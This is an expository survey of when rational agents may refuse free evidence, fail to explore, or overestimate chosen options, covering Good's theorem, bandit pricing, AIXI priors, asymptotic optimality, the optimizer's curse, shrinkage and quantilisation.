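In *Rain*, you choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she predicted you would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You are 50% confident that she predicted you would look.

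Schwarz analyses this case using causal decision theory. If you don't look, you take the white box, which you expect to contain $1 on average, against $0.50 for the black one. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted you would look, so you take the black box. Before looking, you expect that choice to pay only $0.50, because looking can't change what is already in the boxes. You should therefore refuse to look. An evidential decision theorist should also refuse, since looking is evidence of a $1 prize and not looking is evidence of a $2 prize. Looking harms you because it gives you evidence about the prediction as well as the weather, which is irrelevant.

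*Middle Knowledge* describes a case in which a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either. She puts $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Somebody who has seen the boxes hands you a note naming the one with the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you expect $1, since the money is in whichever box you pick. If you read it, you will take the box it names and expect $0.90.

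Schwarz again assumes causal decision theory. If you have no idea which box you will take, each box is worth $0.50 by causal standards. Good's proof values an uninformed choice at the value of the best available act, so here it undervalues choosing now at $0.50, when you can actually expect $1. Evidential decision theory doesn't have this particular problem, because taking a box is itself evidence that the money is there. But an evidential decision theorist would still leave the note unread, because they can expect $1 without reading it and only $0.90 if they read it.

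Only *Newcomb Revelation* requires evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. In this variant, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken your response to this offer into account. If you look, you will take both boxes, because whatever you see, doing so gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. An evidential decision theorist refuses to look and takes only the opaque box, expecting about $1,000,000 instead of about $1,000. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway and has no reason to avoid looking.

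In this case Good's formula gives absurd results. An agent who is sure that she will take one box without looking is nearly sure that the box is full. The formula uses her present credence in each result of looking, so it assigns looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. Good did assume that the success of an act doesn't depend on whether one looks. Brian Skyrms argued in 1990 that the proof holds if the states describe what would causally depend on what, but Schwarz thinks his own other examples cast doubt on this.

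Schwarz therefore proposes a more careful version of the proof with explicit conditions. First, each result must be equally probable whether you suppose that you look or that you act without looking. Second, when a result is true, choosing a given act must give you the same chance of any given utility whether or not you have learned the result. Third, the value of choosing now must equal the value of the best available act. *Crime Novel* breaks the second condition, and *Middle Knowledge* breaks the third. The engineer's test and most other ordinary tests satisfy all three.

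### Blurred evidence

In Ahmed and Salow's first counterexample, which involves no predictors, you are about to glance at an unmarked clock. Its single hand is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions. You can see its position only to within one place, so if it points at 53, you learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

You may buy a bet on an odd number or a bet on an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before you look, you think odd and even are equally likely, so each bet has an expected value of −10 cents and you buy neither. If you look and the hand points at 53, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so your credence in an even number rises to 2/3. The even bet now has an expected value of nearly 7 cents, so you buy it, and you lose 60 cents because 53 is odd. Wherever the hand points, looking leads you to buy the losing bet. Since you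 know this in advance, you should refuse to look.

Your evidence is true and you conditionalise on it correctly, but you end up 2/3 confident in a falsehood every time, so you are very badly calibrated. You could fix this if you noticed which answer you favoured and bet on the other. But to do that you would have to know what your evidence was, and if you knew it was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position gives that evidence. A quick glance could not plausibly tell you that much.

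Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, so Ahmed and Salow must have misdescribed the case. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this dispute, but they argue that if "look before you leap" depends on a controversial theory of perception, it is not the platitude it seems. Another objection is that a glance would leave most of your confidence on the true position. With credence 0.8 in 53 and 0.1 in each neighbour, looking would help. But if each neighbour gets more than 0.25, some price for the bets makes looking harmful. People with imprecise vision might well have credences of either kind, so the example is less secure than the cases with spoilers.

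### Doubting one's future self

Neth's objection seems more robust. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain she will conditionalise. It isn't enough that she will in fact do so, because she decides whether to look based on what she expects now.

Suppose someone is about to flip a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second flip. She wins $1 if she bets correctly and loses $2 if she doesn't. Betting on either heads or tails has an expected value of −$0.50, so she would decline. Before deciding, she can see the first flip for free. It is irrelevant to the second, but Ann thinks there is a probability ε that seeing it will make her commit the gambler's fallacy. She would then be 90% confident that the second flip will come out the other way, and would make a bet that loses $0.50 on average. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look for any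 ε above zero.

In Neth's other example, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first flip is informative. If it lands heads, Ann should become 2/3 confident that the next flip will too. A modest bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, is then worth about $0.33, while a reckless bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, is worth −$2. If she overreacts to the first flip and becomes more than 90% confident, she will prefer the reckless bet. (Neth uses a figure of 90%, but at that confidence the two bets tie.) If the probability of overreacting is ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, and Ann should then refuse to look at free, relevant evidence.

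How much self-doubt would justify refusing free evidence depends on how good the evidence is and how badly the agent might misuse it. Suppose the engineer fears that she might react to her test backwards, launching after a "faulty" result and cancelling after a "sound" one. Reacting backwards is worth −47, and reacting correctly is worth 57. She should still take the test unless the probability of reacting backwards exceeds about 45%.

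Neth argues that any reasonable agent should have some doubt of this kind, because whether she will conditionalise tomorrow is an empirical question, and a stroke or a drug could prevent it. If she gives such failures a probability of zero and then conditionalises, she can never raise that probability, even after learning that she has swallowed a drug that impairs reasoning. Neth notes that malfunction is possible for AI agents too, and plausibly for any physical agent. The same doubt explains why teachers grade papers without names, since they might give too much weight to a student's past marks, and why investors avoid checking their portfolios daily, since they might overreact to small fluctuations. On this account, rational agents can refuse free evidence even if they never reason badly.

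### Agents outside the standard theory

The failures described so far can affect an agent who has precise credences and maximises expected utility. Other failures arise only for agents who don't fit that model.

Bradley and Steele consider agents with *imprecise credences*, beliefs too vague for a single number that are represented by a set of probability functions. Suppose two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are distributed between the urns. Somebody tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

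Before you know which urn the marble comes from, your credence in black is exactly 0.5, because the two urns balance out. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you learn the marble comes from X, your credence spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, since X might contain only white marbles or only black ones. The same happens if you learn it comes from Y. This widening is called *dilation*, and the expected value of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3.

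What you should do next depends on the rule for choosing with imprecise credences. Under *gamma-maximin*, you choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. After learning which urn it is, you would refuse the bet, since its lowest expected utility is −1 and refusing is worth 0. You can foresee this, so learning is worth 0 and staying ignorant is worth 1. You would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) likewise argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* that ignoring relevant information can be better for such agents because it avoids dilation.

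Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee. One member is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and another that they are all in Y. Each has precise credences, so each would want to learn which urn it is if he were betting alone. But neither controls the committee, and both know it will refuse the bet once it learns the urn, so they may agree not to find out.

A more permissive rule excludes an act only if some alternative does better according to every probability function in the set. This rule can permit an agent to refuse free evidence, but Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires her to. They accept this as the best compromise available. They prefer decision theories that permit refusal to those that require it, and cite earlier work showing that no rule for imprecise credences does better.

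Precise credences can also cause trouble if they are spread over infinitely many possibilities in an unusual way. Suppose that two people each choose a positive integer, and that you treat every integer as equally likely. Each integer has probability 0, yet together they have probability 1. Such credences are *merely finitely additive*, because adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities does not give the probability that one of them is true. By symmetry, you think there is a 0.5 chance that the second number is larger than the first. But if you learn that the first number is, say, 7, you become certain that the second is larger, because the only alternatives are the integers from 1 to 7, which together have probability 0. The same would happen whatever the first number was.

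If somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if the second number is larger and loses $2 otherwise, you now value it at −$0.50. You know that you would accept it after learning the first number, whatever it is, so you have a reason not to learn it. The first step of Good's proof fails here because your present credence of 0.5 is not an average of the credences you might have later, all of which are 1. *Improper priors*, which give infinitely many possibilities weights with no finite total, raise similar problems. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) and concluded that the only theory they knew of that never allows paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single proper, countably additive prior.

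Finally, some theorists allow agents to care about risk in ways that expected utility does not capture. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse agent, r might be p², so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Ye gives an example with two lotteries.

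| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) | Risk-weighted value now | Value after ruling out state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

This agent now prefers lottery 1. If she learns that state 3 is false, she will switch to lottery 2, and if it is true, the choice makes no difference. Finding out therefore amounts to taking lottery 2, which she currently likes less, so she refuses the evidence. An expected-utility maximiser would prefer lottery 2 both before and after learning, so she would not have this reason to refuse.

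Common preferences can have the same effect. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. This pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on a payoff they share. In each choice, the two options pay the same in an event with 89% probability. If people learn that this event hasn't happened, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them they will be willing to take the option they now reject.

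Philosophers disagree about whether these cases count against the value of evidence or against the theories that conflict with it. Several decision theorists regard refusing free evidence as obviously irrational, and Neth reports that Buchak herself considers it a serious cost of her theory. Ahmed and Salow respond that the appeal of free evidence isn't neutral between the theories. A little evidence may move your credence away from the truth. An expected-utility maximiser always thinks this risk worth taking if learning is free, but an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might reasonably disagree. Neth argues instead that if expected-utility maximisers who doubt their future reasoning must also sometimes refuse free evidence, such refusals can't by themselves show that the rival theories are wrong.

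### Choosing a plan before looking

Many of these problems arise because the agent expects to act on the evidence in a way she doesn't now approve of. Ahmed and Salow therefore propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can freely do so.

Suppose the engineer can connect the test directly to the launch controls and choose in advance how they respond. She has four options: launch whatever the result (worth 10), cancel whatever the result (worth 0), launch only if the result is "sound" (57), or launch only if it is "faulty" (−47). The first two are the acts she already had. Adding options can't lower the value of the best one, so she does at least as well with the connection as without it. This argument requires only that she can rank her options consistently. She doesn't have to conditionalise, maximise expected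 utility or even see the result.

The argument explains why looking is a bad idea in some of the earlier examples. On this view, learning is valuable when it makes your act depend on the facts in the way you would now want. If you glance at the unmarked clock, your bet will depend on where the hand points, but you will always choose the losing bet. You would gladly set a machine to bet according to the hand's true position instead. Someone with Allais's preferences can choose now to take the certain million whatever she might learn, and lose nothing by her own standards.

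Ye gives a related defence in terms of the plans that evidence makes available. With a 90% reliable test, the engineer can follow a plan that launches 90% of sound devices and 10% of faulty ones. No plan based on an 80% reliable test can achieve this. But she can use the 90% test to achieve anything the 80% test allows, by sometimes ignoring or reversing its result. Ye shows that, in general, one test is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it makes more such plans available.

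Having more plans to choose from helps an agent only if she will follow the one she now considers best, which Ye calls being *resolute*. This is easy for a standard expected-utility maximiser with ordinary evidence, because the act that her best plan prescribes for each result will still look best once she has that result. The risk-averse agent with the two lotteries would have to choose lottery 1 even though she would by then prefer lottery 2. Some philosophers think that rational agents stick to their plans in such cases. Others hold that they should be *sophisticated*, predicting their later preferences and planning around them. Bradley and Steele give the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he won't keep a plan to ignore the sirens.

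Ye doesn't try to cover agents who doubt their own updating, and resolve alone can't help Ann, because she worries that she won't carry out her plan. But she could tie her bet to the coin by arranging in advance to make the modest bet on whichever side comes up first, for an expected $0.33. She would then have no chance to overreact. A strong maximiser searches a large set of plans, so it is more likely to find such arrangements. It would then need to refuse evidence less often than an agent that considers only "look" and "don't look".

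### What a precise maximiser still has reason to refuse

Requiring precise, countably additive credences and expected utility maximisation rules out dilation, the problem with the two integers, and all the cases that depend on special attitudes to risk, but not the other cases. An agent can still have reason to avoid a spoiler, although it is fair to say that the harm lies in the knowledge itself. A predictor can still arrange matters so that looking causes a loss or is bad news, and neither causal nor evidential decision theory protects against every such arrangement. The clock remains a problem if people can have evidence without knowing what it is. And an agent who isn't certain that she will reason well has to weigh the value of the evidence against the damage she might do with it.

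Of these exceptions, predictors like those in Schwarz's examples are rare, though people can also respond in more ordinary ways to knowing what evidence somebody has. Doubt about one's future reasoning is much more common, but it justifies refusing evidence only when the evidence is weak compared with the harm of misusing it. If a maximiser has little such doubt and nobody has anticipated her looking, Good's theorem still gives her a strong reason to take a free test, but only if the test bears on her decision.

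## When maximising leaves an agent ignorant or overoptimistic

Good's theorem covers evidence that an agent can gather without giving up any utility, but gathering most evidence means giving up some. Often an agent can learn what an option is worth only by choosing it over an alternative that it expects to be better. A maximiser may then decide never to find out. Maximising can also make an agent overoptimistic about the option it chooses, because the option that looks best is often one that the agent has overestimated. An agent with the right prior can correct this overestimate without losing any utility, but learning what the other options are worth usually means accepting a lower expected utility.

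### An option not worth trying

Suppose an agent chooses between two options every round, forever. The familiar option always yields a payoff of 0.6. The other, which the agent has never tried, yields either 1 every round or 0 every round, and the agent's credence that it yields 1 is p. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Staying with the familiar option for ever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A single try of the new option settles the question. If it pays 1, the agent keeps it and gets 10. If it pays 0, the agent loses one round and then goes back, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Trying is therefore worth

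10p + 5.4(1 − p) = 5.4 + 4.6p,

which exceeds 6 only if p is greater than 0.6/4.6, or about 0.13. Waiting makes no difference, since nothing the agent sees in the meantime changes p.

At p = 0.1, trying the option is worth 5.86 and never trying it is worth 6, so the optimal agent never tries it. If one in ten such options does yield 1, the agent's credence is calibrated, and it stays calibrated because the agent never gets evidence that would change it. But in one case in ten, the agent gets 6 when it could have had 10.

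Imagine ten of these agents, one of whom has a good option. If they all refuse to try, they get 60 in total. If they all try, they get 10 + 9 × 5.4 = 58.6. Someone who knew which agent had the good option could get them 64, but none of them knows. Refusing therefore maximises expected utility. The agents' beliefs fit their evidence but lack accuracy. A credence of 0.1 has an average Brier score of 0.09, which one try would reduce to 0.

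Watching somebody else try the new option would be worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the same agent. It refuses to try the option itself because it would lose 0.6 nine times in ten, an expected loss of 0.54.

More patient agents explore more. If the familiar option yields s and the discount factor is γ, the agent tries the new option only when p exceeds s(1 − γ)/(1 − γs). With s = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.015 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0015 at γ = 0.999, so an agent with either discount factor would try the new option at p = 0.1. But any agent that discounts at all will, at some low enough credence, never try the new option and so remain ignorant of its value.

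### Prices that teach the seller nothing

In this model a single try reveals everything. When the evidence is noisy, an agent can also try an option, have bad luck and give up on it too soon. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by offering prices and seeing who buys. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which each pull of an arm can pay out and also gives evidence about that arm.

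Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand. He found that in general she is not when she chooses from a finite set of prices, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) report in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experimenting. After a run of refusals, the seller can wrongly conclude that a good price is bad, and once she stops offering it, she never sees the sales that would have corrected her.

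The problem can arise even when the seller can charge any price within a range, rather than one of only a few. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves. At a price of x, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9x if customers are sensitive to price, and with probability 0.8 − 0.3x if they are less sensitive. The best price is about 0.78 for the sensitive customers and 1.33 for the others. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 on both curves, so sales at that price don't help the seller learn which curve is correct.

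Now suppose the seller has a credence of 2/3 that customers are the less sensitive kind. At price x, she expects a sale with probability 1 − 0.5x, so her expected revenue is x − 0.5x², which is highest at x = 1. If she always charges what is best for the next sale, she charges 1, learns nothing and charges 1 again. She expects half her customers to buy, and half do, so she sees no sign of error. Yet the right price would earn her 7% more if customers are the less sensitive kind and 9% more if they are the sensitive kind.

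Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's credences eventually settle whatever her pricing policy, though not necessarily on the truth. They also show that sellers who consider only the next sale can fix this by avoiding prices at which a sale is equally likely on both hypotheses. Charging 0.9 instead of 1 would lose the seller about 1% of her expected revenue, and the chance of a sale would then be 0.59 on one hypothesis and 0.53 on the other. Under such policies, credences approach the truth exponentially fast, and the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the demand curve from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers come.

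An agent that looks further ahead can still fail to learn the truth. In a 1984 paper by Andrew McLennan, the seller plans over an infinite future and takes the value of learning into account, yet for some pairs of demand curves there is a positive probability that she never learns which is true. Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial to this result. As in the two-option model, the benefits of learning come later than the losses.

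None of this establishes how much an agent loses by remaining ignorant. *Guarantees in Price Experimentation* points out that existing models don't describe how far off prices end up, or in which direction, when learning stays incomplete. The loss is under 10% in the demand-curve example but 40% for the unlucky agents in the two-option model.

An agent must give up even more to learn from someone who would rather not be understood. Loginova and Taylor consider a single buyer who will return for a second purchase. He wants the seller to believe that he won't pay much, so he may refuse a high price he would otherwise accept. His refusals are then weaker evidence about what he would pay, and the seller typically does best to post a price that reveals nothing about him.

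### An ideal reasoner with a bad prior

The sellers in these examples consider only a few hypotheses, so a better reasoner might avoid their problems. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It starts with a prior over these environments, conditionalises on everything it observes, and takes the acts with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, but it models what unlimited reasoning power would achieve.

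AIXI's prior favours environments with short descriptions, and a description's length depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts a sequence of symbols, the choice of language matters little, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

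For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. It gives a weight of, say, 99% to a world that behaves as usual while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. Everything else gets the remaining 1%. If perfect reward for ever is worth 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

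While the agent obeys, the punishing world and the usual mixture of worlds predict exactly the same observations, so conditionalising on those observations can't change their relative weights, and the agent keeps obeying. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, but its dogma gets only every third bit right. It earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2.

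AIXI's estimate of what its policy will earn still converges to the truth as it follows that policy. It goes wrong only about acts it never takes, so it never tests those predictions. AIXI is in a worse position than the agent with p = 0.1, because its 99% credence in a punishing world doesn't match any frequency, while that agent's credence in the untried option matched the frequency of good options. But neither agent can learn from its own experience whether its belief about the untried act is well founded. A good record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that an agent's beliefs about things it has always avoided are accurate.

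Such priors are less worrying if they are only a mathematical curiosity. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural prior. If the threshold is 0.01, a language with the dogma built in needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary one. One could require that the language translate briefly into some reference language, but somebody would still have to choose the reference language. The construction works against Bayesian learners in general, with a few exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences under any such prior, because future punishment can't deter it. Agents whose horizon grows without limit are also exceptions if they can always return to any state they have left.

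Leike and Hutter's examples are worst cases, and they don't imply that an agent with a sensible prior would behave so badly. More generally, they show that an agent can keep any bias in its prior if it explores only as much as is optimal under that prior.

### Exploring enough to be sure

An obvious response is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximised its expected utility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. In the two-option model with p = 0.1, an agent that drew afresh every round would try the new option within ten rounds on average. Its expected utility would fall from 6 to about 5.93, but it would be sure to learn about the new option eventually.

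With enough exploration of the right kind, an agent can become *asymptotically optimal*. In any computable environment, it will eventually do as well as possible from the position it has reached, either at every step or on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can achieve the stricter, every-step version by exploring more when it expects to learn more, although Leike and Hutter's survey of optimality notions lists that version as impossible. The question remained open for agents with an unbounded horizon.

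Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the loss of that ability incapacitation, because an agent with no means of destroying itself could do very little in the real world.

The proof supposes that the agent tries some sequence of acts only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give perfect reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, so it can't give up on the sequence. It therefore tries every sequence of acts again and again, for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of them carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred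 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly perfect reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also concerns infinite time and doesn't establish how soon disaster comes. Still, asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Achieving low regret relative to the best policy from the start would be even harder.

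One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but he thought it very unlikely and never tried. A Bayesian maximiser would not try either. In their example, a safe act gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky act gives 0 up to some unknown time and 1 after that. The prior probability that the risky act never gives a reward is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the risky act at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the act will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying safe. The agent then stops exploring for good, which Cohen and colleagues regard as reasonable given how dangerous exploration is.

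One proposed compromise is Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. However, it isn't guaranteed to find anything better than what the mentor does, and someone has to supply a mentor who won't do anything disastrous.

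### The highest of many estimates

A strong maximiser can often compare its options without trying them, by estimating the value of each from what it already knows and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even if each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of three options whose true value is 0, with independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty options, it overestimates by about 2 on average.

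The curse weakens as the gaps between the options' true values grow, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the average disappointment with three options falls to 0.54 when the gap between true values is 1, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

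In a more typical case, the true values of the ten options also vary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. The true value of that option averages only 1.09.

The reason is that true values and errors have the same distribution here. If all you know is that the two add up to 2.18, you have no reason to attribute more of the total to one than to the other, so each has an expected value of 1.09. A Bayesian agent therefore halves every estimate. In general, it multiplies each estimate by

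1/(1 + error variance/variance of true values)

and adds back the rest of the prior mean, which is 0 here. This correction is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean.

Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the error model are right. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem, objected that shrinkage only produces another batch of estimates, so choosing the highest should bring the curse back. Smith and Winkler explain that it doesn't because Bayesian estimates condition on what the agent knows. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the agent knows the estimates, not the true value, when it chooses. A Bayesian estimate is right on average given all the original estimates. Since these determine which option wins, the agent learns nothing new from seeing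 which one won.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, halving them doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same option and gets 1.09 either way. Its overoptimism still matters if it must compare that option with something else. If offered a certain 1.5 instead, an agent that expected the full 2.18 would decline and get 0.41 less on average.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinkage can change how the options rank. Suppose one option has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. The formula reduces the estimates to 1.2 and 0.6, so the agent should choose the first option, even though its original estimate was lower. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes each held 45 coins, but their labels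 were so noisy that one was marked 60. A tenth box had a reliable label of 50. Anyone who went by the highest label would have chosen the box marked 60 over the tenth box.

This problem can affect any comparison between well-studied and speculative options. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that it arises when donors compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor households, because estimates of the research's value are much more uncertain.

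### When the correction is wrong

Shrinkage removes the bias only if the agent knows how widely true values vary and how large its errors are. The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025) accepts that this Bayesian solution works but asks where the agent would get the probability distributions it needs. An agent that uses the wrong distributions can still be badly overoptimistic.

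Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5, but the agent believes it is 1. It should multiply its estimates by 0.2 but multiplies them by 0.5. With ten options, the winning estimate averages 1.72, so the agent expects a value of 0.86 on average but gets 0.34.

*Heavy-tailed* errors, which are occasionally enormous, do more harm. Suppose the agent is right about how the true values are distributed, but one estimate in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. If it doesn't allow for this, it still halves every estimate.

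| Options compared | Overestimate of the winner if the agent's model is right | If true values vary half as much as it believes | If one error in a hundred is wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.09 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.63 | 19 |

Widening the search makes both failures worse, because the winner comes from further out in the distribution, where a mistaken model does the most damage. Nine in ten searches over ten options contain no wild errors, but in a search over a thousand, the winner nearly always has one. Its estimate averages about 15, which the agent halves to 7.6, but the option is worth only 0.24 on average. The same agent would have got about 1 by comparing ten options. A stronger maximiser can therefore be worse off than a weaker one with the same beliefs about its errors.

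Some other mistakes about the prior have different effects. If the agent's only mistake is to put the average true value too high by 1, it overestimates every option by 0.5, however many it compares, and still picks the right one. If it thinks true values vary less than they do, it will underestimate the option it picks, and it may also reject good options in favour of a safe alternative.

Tětek and colleagues proved limits on the loss from slightly wrong beliefs, but those limits don't protect against this, since they assume that the error never exceeds a fixed size. The researchers acknowledge that a distribution in which larger errors are rarer might be more realistic.

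An agent that responds to evidence should notice some of these mistakes. If all its errors were as small as it believed, an estimate of 15 would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so it should conclude that its error model is wrong. An agent that allowed for very large errors from the start would make this correction automatically. It would value an option with an estimate of 4.3 at about 1.9, but one with an estimate of 6 at only about 0.3, because an estimate that high is probably the result of such an error. The agents in the table go wrong because they are certain of their error model, so no evidence can lead them to doubt it.

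### What the remedies give up

An agent can use the estimates themselves to work out how far to shrink them. If it knows the size of its errors, any extra variation among the estimates must come from the true values. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. It works much better when the agent compares many options. With ten options, the observed variance is typically off by nearly half, which is too imprecise to reveal that the true values vary half as much as the agent believed. With a thousand, it is typically off by only 4% or 5%.

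Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this family reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on real data at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. This is encouraging, but the method was tested in a setting with a steady supply of similar estimates, and an agent choosing among unprecedented plans has much less to learn from.

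Shrinkage doesn't reduce an agent's utility when its model is right. Other remedies protect an agent whose model may be wrong, but they reduce its utility if the model turns out to be right.

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the search for the best option with a random choice among the good ones. For example, the agent might rank a thousand options by estimated utility and pick one at random from the top hundred. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole thousand. If 1% of the options have wildly wrong estimates, the agent has at most a 10% chance of picking one of them, however attractive they look. The agent doesn't need to know which estimates are wrong, or why.

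*Pessimism* means judging options by a low estimate of their value instead of an average one. Cohen and colleagues list several versions from research on safe exploration, such as choosing the option with the highest minimum expected reward over a range of plausible models, or adding a penalty for risk. The simplest version deducts a safety margin from each estimate in proportion to its likely error. If the agent believes all its estimates are equally reliable, it deducts the same amount from each and picks the same option as before. It will expect less from that option, but how much it should deduct depends on how many options it compared. The margin that is correct on average is 1.09 for ten options and 2.29 for a thousand.

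Here is how much the chosen option is really worth on average under each rule, with a thousand options.

| Rule | All errors ordinary | One error in a hundred wild |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every estimate and take the highest | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| Deduct the same margin from every estimate and take the highest | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| Pick at random from the top hundred | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Take the highest Bayesian estimate, allowing for wild errors | 2.1 | 1.9 |

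The quantiliser loses almost half the available value when the errors are ordinary, and its performance barely changes when some of them are wild. The Bayesian agent that allows for wild errors does better in both cases, but unlike the quantiliser, it needs to know roughly how common and how large those errors are. The better choice therefore depends on how well the agent understands its own mistakes.

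Pessimism helps when the agent knows which estimates are unreliable, but it can go too far. Suppose one option has an estimate of 0.3 with an error standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 1. After shrinkage, they are worth about 0.3 and 1. An agent that deducts two standard deviations values them at 0.1 and 0, so it picks the first and loses about 0.7. Pessimism also makes incomplete learning worse. In the two-option model, an agent that assumes the worst about anything untried would refuse the new option even at p = 0.9, when trying it is worth 9.54 and refusing it is worth 6.

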